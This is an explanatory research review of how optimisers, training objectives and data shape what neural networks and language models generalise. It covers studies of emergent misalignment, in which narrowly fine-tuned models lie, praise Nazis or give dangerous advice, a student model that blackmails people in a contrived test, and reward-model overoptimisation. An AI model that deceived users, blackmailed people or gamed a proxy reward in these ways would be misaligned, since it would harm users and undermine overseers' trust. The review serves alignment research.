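Byrnes says one way to avoid the problem is to give AIs social and moral drives like ours and accept whatever they come to value after learning and reflection. People already do this with their children's generation. This approach fits Pope's proposal to copy how people form values, although Byrnes doubts that current training produces such drives. People would also have to endorse the AIs' extensions of human values before knowing what they are.

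## Does the optimiser change what a network learns from the same data?

The plan to choose optimisers for the solutions they find can work only if two optimisers that train the same network on the same data produce networks that behave differently in new situations. Researchers have tested this on images, text and toy problems, and they mostly agree that the optimiser makes a difference. In 2026, however, they reached opposite conclusions about whether Muon, which many developers have adopted for its speed, helps or harms generalisation.

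### Adam and SGD under distribution shift

Researchers call Adam adaptive because it sets a separate step size for each weight, whereas SGD is non-adaptive. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja et al., 2022) compared three non-adaptive and two adaptive optimisers on ten datasets, examining over 20,000 trained models.

They needed so many because earlier comparisons had contradicted each other, largely because of tuning. If the ε in Adam's divisor is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients). With unlimited tuning, Adam can therefore never do worse than momentum SGD. Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of ε than people use in practice, but kept Adam adaptive.

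In the new situations, networks that had learned from photographs had to classify sketches, for example, or objects on swapped backgrounds. Adaptive and non-adaptive optimisers did about equally well on familiar data, but on the shifted data the best non-adaptive model beat the best adaptive one on 10 of 12 tasks, where a task is a dataset paired with an architecture. When the researchers compared momentum SGD with Adam at equal accuracy on familiar data, SGD did better on the shifted data in 11 of 12 tasks.

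These counts make the effect look more uniform than it was. Four of the ten wins were by less than one percentage point. The largest gap by far was in rating online comments for toxicity, where the best non-adaptive model scored 60.1% and the best adaptive one 46.8%. Of the twelve tasks, this is the closest to human values, since its labels are human judgements. But the shift was in which demographic groups the comments mentioned, and the standard of toxicity stayed the same.

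The most striking exception was a set of coloured handwritten digits, in which colour predicts the label during training and the opposite label at test. With a four-layer network, the adaptive optimiser RMSProp reached 89.3% accuracy, while the best non-adaptive optimiser reached 40.6%. Naganuma and colleagues think the adaptive optimisers memorised the training images, including those with wrong labels, and so happened not to rely on colour. With a deeper network on the same digits, momentum SGD scored 33.5% and Adam 31.5%, both worse than guessing between the two labels. Adam's apparent resistance to the spurious colour therefore depended on the architecture.

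### Learning features one at a time or all at once

That study doesn't cover Muon, which is more recent. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse it using deep linear networks, which only multiply an input by several weight matrices in turn. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its training is simple enough to follow exactly. The relation it has to learn consists of independent patterns, each with a strength s.

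Suppose there are two layers that start equally small. Let σ be how much of a pattern the network has learned so far and t the training time. With suitably scaled inputs, gradient descent gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

and a simplified Muon gives

σ(t) = min(t², s)

The simplified version computes UVᵀ exactly and uses only the current gradient instead of an accumulated one.

Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, with long pauses in between. Simplified Muon learns them together without the pauses, which is much of the reason it is fast. For example, with one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1, both starting at σ = 0.001, gradient descent has learned half of the stronger pattern by about t = 1.04 but less than 1% of the weaker one. At t = 1, simplified Muon has learned the same amount of each, which is all of the weaker pattern and a quarter of the stronger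 one.

Dragutinović and colleagues credit these results to earlier work. Their own theorem concerns linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to relate words. Attention has several parallel units called heads, which learn one after another under gradient descent but all at once and at the same rate under simplified Muon. The proof assumes tiny initial weights that already line up with the patterns in the data, though simulations without this alignment behaved similarly.

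A network that learns one pattern at a time is biased towards simplicity, because it passes through solutions that use a single pattern before it adds another. Whether this bias is good depends on which pattern is strongest.

### The digit and the pixel

To test an ordinary non-linear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one lit pixel to every image in a set of handwritten digits. The pixel was in the same place in every image of a given digit and in a different place for each digit, so a network could label every training image correctly using either the handwriting or the pixel. They then tested the trained networks on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in another digit's position.

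When the two cues conflicted, the network trained with SGD followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both cues, since a simple linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer of either one could identify the handwritten digit or the pixel perfectly. The optimiser changed how heavily the answer depended on each cue. An assistant's network could similarly detect that a proposal involves a lie and still base its verdict mainly on the time saved.

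Making the pixel brighter reversed the result. SGD learns the stronger pattern first, which is the handwriting when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns the two patterns more evenly, which becomes an advantage when the pixel is bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. This contradicts earlier claims that SGD's simplicity bias always makes it worse than Adam or Muon at avoiding spurious features.

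The brightness comparison used each network's best score, at any point in training, on the test without the spurious pixel. A developer without such a test wouldn't know when to stop training. The dependence on brightness is the same weakness as in the single-proposal example, where switching from hours to minutes could change which feature the optimiser favoured. Nobody has measured whether honesty or convenience is the stronger pattern in a person's record of approvals.

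### Unseen combinations

Dragutinović and colleagues also used a toy task to test whether a network forms one shared representation for many jobs, as defenders of general methods hope it will for honesty. Their network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, which might stand for things such as text, images and sound. Every source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was always to turn a number into the same fixed output. Each source and destination had its own layer of weights, but every signal passed through one shared middle layer.

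Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and destination. The network could memorise each of the 14 separately, since the shared layer was large enough, or learn a common representation of the numbers that would also work for the other 35. The network trained with SGD learned the common representation and produced the right outputs for unseen pairings. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 but failed on unseen pairings. Both optimisers had driven the training loss to essentially zero, so more training on the same pairings wouldn't have helped.

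Under gradient descent, a representation that serves many pairings grows faster than one that serves a single pairing, because the gradients from all its pairings add up. It therefore comes to dominate. Muon removes this advantage by taking equal steps for both.

A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) gave a similar result. It learned to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. It trained on steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, and was then tested on steps of 2 backwards. When trained with SGD, it handled these nearly as well as steps of 2 forwards, but when trained with Muon it did badly.

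This second result is fragile. In the researchers' own checks, SGD also failed when they replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the −log p loss that language models use. It failed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, and again when they added the extra layers that normally follow attention. Language models generally have all three features. SGD also struggled with smaller attention heads. Adam and AdamW did not learn the backward step in the original set-up either, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to Muon.

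The researchers also tried training with Muon on a curriculum that introduced the steps in stages, but it didn't help. Having the weights start learning in stages did help AdamW, though success varied greatly with the learning rate. This fits their explanation, because staggering the weights imposes the one-at-a-time order that SGD follows anyway.

### Muon on larger networks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used more realistic models and came to a much more favourable view of Muon. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, and ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, on web text. Within each model, every optimiser had the same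 data and training budget, and its learning rate was tuned separately. They did not train the language models with SGD because it doesn't work well on them.

The robustness test used images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity, and text with typing errors. The score for text is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next piece of text, so lower is better.

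| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged images | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged images | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |
| Smaller GPT-2, perplexity on misspelt text | – | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| Larger GPT-2, perplexity on misspelt text | – | 33.64 | 31.92 |

Muon had the best average every time. Its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small enough to be chance, but its leads on ViT-S and the smaller GPT-2 are well outside the variation between three training runs. The larger GPT-2 had only one run per optimiser. A network that is better at its original task will usually perform better on damaged inputs too, so these scores alone don't separate robustness from general quality.

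To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained a simple classifier on top of each to recognise satellite scenes, flowers, food or cars. Muon had the highest average score in all eight combinations of network and task, though some differences were tiny. On cars, ViT-S scored 46.4% after Muon, 44.8% after Adam and 40.4% after SGD. On satellite scenes, all three scored between 95.4% and 95.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned the language models on instructions, always using Adam so that only the original optimiser differed. The models originally trained with Muon had lower perplexity on all three instruction datasets.

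Ruan and colleagues also prove a theorem about why. Classes in their model come in groups, as beagles and retrievers both belong to dogs. Each input carries a group signal of strength a and a class signal of strength b, where b is at least as large as a. The quantity to watch is ρ, which says how much more strongly a trained classifier separates groups than classes within a group. With n classes per group, a simplified Muon and a simplified Adam give

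ρ(Muon) = √(1 + a²n/b²)

ρ(Adam) = 1 + an/b

If a and b are equal and each group has 100 classes, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Given a beagle, Adam's classifier reaches the same loss by scoring "beagle" far above "lorry" but much less far above "retriever". In Muon's more balanced solution, the right answer leads the runner-up by a larger average margin, so it takes a bigger disturbance to change the prediction. The proof covers the limit of many groups and many classes. Muon also beats plain gradient descent in this model, except when training continues until the loss is extremely small.

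Both signals in the theorem are genuine, so learning them evenly does no harm. If the group signal were a spurious pixel, we could not tell from the theorem which optimiser generalises better.

### Why both results can hold

Both teams found a higher effective rank with Muon than with SGD, but they interpret it differently. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a network's internal activity uses. Ruan and colleagues averaged it over the layers of ViT-S and got 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. They interpret the higher number as a richer set of features. In the task with seven sources, the shared layer had an effective rank of about four when trained with SGD, which is all the task needs. It was much higher with simplified Muon, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation.

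Each interpretation fits the shift tested in its paper. Blur and typing errors destroy some of the cues in an input, so a network that uses many cues still has others. When a familiar source is paired with a new destination, all the cues remain, but the network needs to have learned one rule, and the extra directions let it store fourteen separate answers instead. In the pixel task, using more cues helps when the dominant cue is spurious and harms when it isn't. So an assistant might cope well with a user's misspelt messages and still not carry honesty over from email to banking.

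The transfer tests are also limited as evidence about values because they included labels for the new task, which the added classifier could use to pick out the useful features. A network that represents both honesty and time saved is similarly well placed to learn how to weigh them if the user judges some contested cases. Without such judgements, as in the pixel task, the network has to rely on the weighting it already has.

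Most of the bad results for Muon also come from comparisons with SGD, while most of the good ones come from comparisons with Adam. Language model developers will usually be choosing between AdamW and Muon, and for that choice the evidence from these two papers mostly favours Muon. However, Dragutinović and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yuxing Liu and others, who found that GPT-2 memorised more with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

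### Paths between solutions

AdamW and Muon both commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With decay of strength λ, AdamW can only settle where no single weight is larger than 1/λ, while Muon can only settle where no weight matrix stretches any input by a factor of more than 1/λ. When λ is 1, a 10-by-10 matrix of ones meets AdamW's condition, but Muon could not settle on it because it stretches some inputs tenfold.

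Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that if a network's single hidden layer is wide enough, a continuous path of equally good solutions joins any two that meet the same optimiser's condition. The sets of solutions for two optimisers may overlap or be entirely separate, depending on the weight decay. They also construct a problem for a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon both reach zero loss, but every path from one solution to the other passes through higher loss.

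They found no such barrier in GPT-2. Loss rose along a straight line between two trained models, but other paths kept it low, even between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. Along those paths, the weight matrices changed smoothly from the profile of strengths typical of one optimiser to that of the other. Some intermediate models generalised better to unfamiliar data.

For GPT-2, a path of models with similarly low loss connects the AdamW and Muon solutions, so the two optimisers do not seem to lead to isolated valleys. The training loss gives little reason to prefer one of these models to another. However, very different weights can compute the same function, so a difference in weights is weaker evidence of different behaviour than the pixel task provides. Zhang and colleagues also don't say which point on the path would have the better values.

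### How much the optimiser matters beside other causes

In the tests on damaged images, the choice of optimiser changed accuracy by at most 6.6 percentage points within one architecture. With Adam, ViT-S scored about 26 points higher than ResNet-18, but it was also twice the size and trained for three times as long, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the architecture. The better optimiser also depended on the architecture, since SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18 but lost to it on ViT-S.

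In an older experiment, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2022) used no optimiser and instead drew the weights of small networks at random until a draw fit the training data. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent that reached a similar loss. If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, the optimiser doesn't need a special bias to find a good one. The method only works with very few examples, though. If a random network gets each yes-or-no label right half the time, fitting 30 labels takes about a billion draws.

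Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) later used random networks to separate the effects of the optimiser and the architecture, again with little data. They found that wider networks generalised better because of a bias in SGD, whereas the harm from extra depth came from the architecture. The random-search result therefore does not rule out a role for the optimiser. That result also concerns only new examples of a familiar kind, so the rule shared by most of the weight settings could still be "approve what saves time".

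Changing the objective is another alternative. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups and works on whichever group is doing worst:

objective = the largest, over all groups, of the group's average loss

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. It searches for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. That representation should then exclude a background that appears with cows in one place and camels in another.

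In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which tests such methods on seven image datasets, tuning each with equal care. Ordinary training on the average loss did about as well as the special objectives, and none beat it by more than a point on average. Junbum Cha and colleagues later reported a gain of 1.6 points with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps to reach a flatter region of the loss. SWAD changes the training procedure but not the objective, so this result modestly supports those who look to optimisation. Naganuma and colleagues repeated their comparison with IRM and found much the same differences between optimisers as with ordinary training.

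Shiori Sagawa and colleagues had already found that a robust objective may achieve little when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Group DRO helped substantially when they combined it with unusually strong regularisation or stopped training early. The assistant's problem is more basic. Its record contains no lies, so no way of grouping or weighting that record would reveal that its rule permits lying.

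On these image, text and toy tasks, the optimiser can affect which cue a network follows and whether it finds a rule that covers unseen combinations. But which optimiser did better depended on the architecture, the type of shift and the brightness of one pixel. A developer choosing an optimiser to promote honesty would need to know how strongly honesty and competing cues show up in the training data, and none of these experiments measured that for any human value.

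## Does the training method change which values a language model generalises?

Most experiments comparing optimisers used digits, photographs and text prediction rather than testing the values of an AI system. The closest test for values uses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a language model behave badly on many other subjects. Researchers can vary one part of the training and measure whether the model still behaves badly on those subjects.

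### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to programming requests. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and much weaker in two smaller Qwen models. Later researchers produced it consistently in models with only 0.5 billion weights, and using data as mild as unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

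Some of these models still give mostly normal answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained the model Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers to Betley's eight main test questions were both coherent and misaligned.

Such rates are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers shifts the rates substantially, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model's apparent recovery, almost immediate after a handful of good examples, depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

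### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

A dataset of bad medical advice fits the lessons "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" equally well. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They found the broad solution more stable, and more efficient because it needs a smaller total change to the weights, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). A penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed the broad misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

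A version of the earlier single-proposal example shows why gradient training might behave like this. Suppose weight a controls a general tendency to give harmful answers and weight b affects only medical questions. The harm score is 2a + b on medical questions and 2a on all others. The data contain only harmful medical answers, which require 2a + b = 1. Fitting them takes a change of 0.5 in a alone or 1 in b alone, so learning to give harmful answers in general takes a smaller change than learning to give them only to medical questions.

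Gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at (0.4, 0.2), which gives non-medical questions a harm score of 0.8. A penalty on harm outside medicine would push the weights towards (0, 1), where the model is misaligned only on medical questions. If training then continued without the penalty and with slight weight decay, the weights would drift back to about (0.4, 0.2), because that solution has a smaller norm.

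Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, ends at (1/3, 1/3) and gives other questions a score of 0.67. In this example, the optimiser therefore affects how far the harm spreads but doesn't prevent it from spreading. The factor of 2 is an assumption based on the idea that a pretrained network already represents harmfulness in general, so a small change can bring it out.

A preference for broad lessons can be useful. A developer who trains an assistant to be honest in emails would like it to be honest in banking too. But the measurements of efficiency and stability concern harmful data, and we can't assume that good behaviour spreads as easily.

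### Searching for a narrower solution

Changing how a model is trained might still lead it to learn something narrower. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In some runs the step size fell along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and in others it rose and fell in cycles.

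A model that learned little from the harmful data would do little harm, so Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. They recorded the largest gap in alignment score among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

On 24 questions from the original research, the largest gap between training methods was 16 to 17 points. It fell to about 4 points on 200 general user questions and about 2 on 320 questions designed to elicit harm. When the researchers cut these larger sets to 24 questions, the gaps grew to between 10 and 19 points, so the large gap on the original questions is probably mostly noise. Runs that fitted the harmful data better were generally more harmful. On the 320 questions, training loss correlated with the harmlessness score at 0.75 across runs.

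This is good evidence that these schedules made little difference, but it covers only one model and one narrow dataset. The experiment also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This may have limited how much the resulting models could differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have reached the same valley of the loss. They varied the schedule rather than the optimiser, and leave the sharpness of the valleys, which SAM is designed to reduce, for later work.

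### Predicting where the harm spreads

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is as mysterious as its name suggests. They argue that harm spreads mostly to prompts that the network already represented as similar to the training data. To test this, they chose 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity on each prompt and compared it with the average activity on the training prompts:

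distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 when the two patterns point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score the harmfulness of their answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, so they could predict much of the pattern in advance. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

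Individual answers are less predictable than this suggests. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from the prompts being open-ended. The researchers found no strong relation of this kind for insecure code.

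They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote a false answer about blood donation as a computer function that returned the same answer. Changing the format alone cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and advice had a stronger effect than code. An assistant that learned to lie in emails might therefore lie most readily in tasks that its network represents as similar to email, and people can't easily tell which tasks those are.

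Li and colleagues' results complicate one popular explanation, that harmful training always moves a network's internal activity in the same direction. They found similar directions after training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated ones after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

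The other explanation is that the model takes on an evil persona. Li and colleagues instructed models to be evil without fine-tuning them, and found that distance from the insecure-code data then barely predicted harm on average (a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on that data). But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning. The persona explanation could also fit the fine-tuning results, because training might make an evil persona more likely in some contexts than in others. So the experiment is evidence against a complete switch to one evil persona, but not against every version of the explanation.

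Distance also failed to predict how small changes in wording affected harm scores. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question produced an average spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A direction fitted to the models' earlier harm scores predicted these effects better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. An assistant whose honesty depends on stray characters does not apply that value consistently, even if its average score looks acceptable.

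### Changing the objective to contain the harm

Kaczér and colleagues tested ways for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models to prevent emergent misalignment during training. Some change the training method, including this addition to the objective:

loss = error on the new data + λ × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities for the next piece of text differ from the original's, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts. Another method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the network's internal activity instead.

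In preventive steering, developers add an artificial "evil" pattern to the network's activity during training and remove it afterwards. Because the pattern is already present, the weights are less likely to change to produce it themselves. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but developers use a written instruction to be evil during training, so that training on bad answers has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

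The last approach mixes safe examples into the harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues tried random examples, and also examples that a misaligned model would find much less likely than an aligned one would. They scored each example by

s = (misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

An answer with losses of 1.5 and 0.5 scores about 2, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores about 0.1 and does little to distinguish good behaviour from bad. The highest-scoring answers were often refusals. Training on these made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

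They wanted a defence that stopped broad misalignment without preventing the model from learning harmless tasks, or a narrow task that called for relatively harmless bad behaviour:

| Defence | Stops broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
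| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random safe examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected safe examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the training objective can therefore contain the harm, but the KL penalty does so by limiting all changes in the model's behaviour. It performed poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its original behaviour. Preventive steering worked well in supervised fine-tuning but could stop the model from learning at all in reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting was less effective in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 32-billion-parameter one.

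Selected examples gave the best results overall, and they work by changing the data. They also depend on a human judgement about values, since someone has to decide beforehand which models count as aligned or misaligned.

A model that passes these tests may still be misaligned in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* examined common remedies, including inoculation prompts and later fine-tuning on good data. These remedies made the misbehaviour depend on context. The treated models answered ordinary questions well, but misbehaved broadly again when the test included cues from the harmful training context.

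### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers usually follow it with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances of four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

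Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects that depended on the data. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became much more neutral on immigration (up 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1), and most of this change happened in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive (up 0.15). Both shifts matched the most common stance in the training data, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political opinions.

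Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimisation methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model to produce responses a reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the supervised model as a reference. SimPO has no reference model, and trains the language model to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

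With standard preference data, the researchers report little change in values, and explain that the preferred and rejected responses usually differed in style rather than stance. But not all the changes they measured were small. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18 and PPO by 0.11, while DPO raised support by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10.

The researchers next had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generate 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive response was always labelled as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO did not change it. When the researchers reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the supervised model had rarely expressed that stance.

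So the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal, even when the preference data is identical. Part of the difference depends on settings, since PPO changed the model more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened its KL penalty. The three methods also differ in their objectives, so the result is not evidence about optimisers in the strict sense. The training pairs covered the same 11 topics as the test questions, so the result also does not show how values extend to new cases. A model can also support a policy in conversation without acting on that view.

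Evidence from much larger models also points to the supervised stage. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the finished products on ethical dilemmas, dangerous requests and opportunities to cheat at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not apply to other model families.

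Reinforcement learning can still affect what a model learns from supervised training, because developers often take the example responses from an existing model, which may have acquired its habits through reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated how such habits pass from one model to another. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with responses from different teacher models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, the student sometimes blackmailed people in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026. The student did not pick up these traits when trained on the original responses from the Olmo project.

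Switching the teacher on the 540 prompts that involved role-play was enough to turn the blackmail on or off, and switching it on the 734 prompts that mentioned dates did the same for the confusion about the year. Both sets were a small share of the total. Yet deleting those prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining responses still implied the same behaviour. If these results extend to honesty, deleting every lie from an assistant's training data might achieve little, and replacing the lies with honest responses would be more promising.

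### Optimisation settings and the missing comparison

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, and the optimisation settings seem to affect how much. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% in Llama models, without making them less useful. Keeping a running average of the weights also helped preserve safety. The researchers counted unsafe responses by searching for keywords, which is a crude measure.

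This is compatible with the small effect of learning-rate schedules on emergent misalignment. Gentler training can preserve a model's safety when the data are harmless, because the model can learn the task without becoming unsafe. But if the data teach harm, fitting them better tends to make the model less safe.

The nearest thing to a test of a different optimiser uses a form of SAM. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, call their method ShaPO. It takes SAM's uphill step only in a selected set S of the weights:

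w′ = w + ρg_S / ‖g_S‖

Here g_S is the gradient for the selected weights alone, and the rest of the update matches SAM's. To choose these weights, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe responses using the network's internal activity, then selected the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with that distinction. They report that disturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the preference loss.

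Yang and colleagues used ShaPO to train models on one set of safety preferences, then tested them on that set and four other benchmarks. They also ran a separate test with some of the training labels corrupted. They report consistently safer behaviour than with popular preference methods, which supports the idea that the way a model learns affects how well its safety carries over. But ShaPO also changes the objective, and it needs labelled examples of safety to choose the weights, so some of the information comes from people, as it did with the matrix diag(1, 0), which ignored time saved.

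Searches found no study that swaps Adam for Muon and then measures a language model's values or safety behaviour. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares the two optimisers on language and vision benchmarks. It finds that models pretrained with one do worse when fine-tuned with the other, apparently because the switch disrupts what they had learned. Restricting the weight changes with LoRA reduces the problem. Developers can still choose the optimiser for fine-tuning, as Pascanu and colleagues pointed out, but most open models were pretrained with Adam, which makes Muon a less practical choice for them.

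### How much each part contributes

No experiment has varied the data, the objective and the optimiser together, and the existing studies use different scales, so we can rank the effects of these three factors only roughly. The data rank first, since training on different responses to the same prompts can give a model different traits, and even a change of format can halve the spread of misalignment. A developer who wants to change a model's values should probably start with the data.

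The training objective is a secondary factor, though its effect is large in some settings, as the difference between DPO and PPO shows. Many of the successful changes to the objective, such as adding a KL penalty, keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. This protects values the model already has, but it does not teach an assistant that has never handled money how to apply its honesty to banking.

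It is unknown how much the optimiser affects which values a model generalises. The small effect of learning-rate schedules suggests that the optimiser's effect may be modest once models fit the data equally well, but in the pixel experiment SGD and Muon led networks to rely on different cues. A direct test would need fairly little compute, since emergent misalignment occurs even in models with 0.5 billion weights. Researchers could pretrain small models with AdamW and with Muon, fine-tune each with its own optimiser on the same bad medical advice until the losses match, and compare how far the harmful behaviour spreads to other topics.

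## Does optimising an imperfect objective harder help or hurt?

Better optimisation produces a higher score on the objective a developer has chosen, but that objective usually only approximates what people want. A reward model, for example, learns from a limited number of human comparisons and has to extrapolate to other cases. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law does not specify how much optimisation is too much, which researchers have since tried to measure.

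### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

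One method of optimisation was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. For both, the researchers recorded d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

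As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score was still rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d)

Here a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains turn into losses. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10, where the optimised model is no better than the one it started from. If a worse proxy doubles b to 0.2, the reward at d = 1 falls slightly to 0.8, but the peak halves to 1.25 and comes earlier, at d = 2.5. Flaws in an objective therefore matter little under light optimisation but become much more harmful as optimisation increases.

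These coefficients are only illustrative, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

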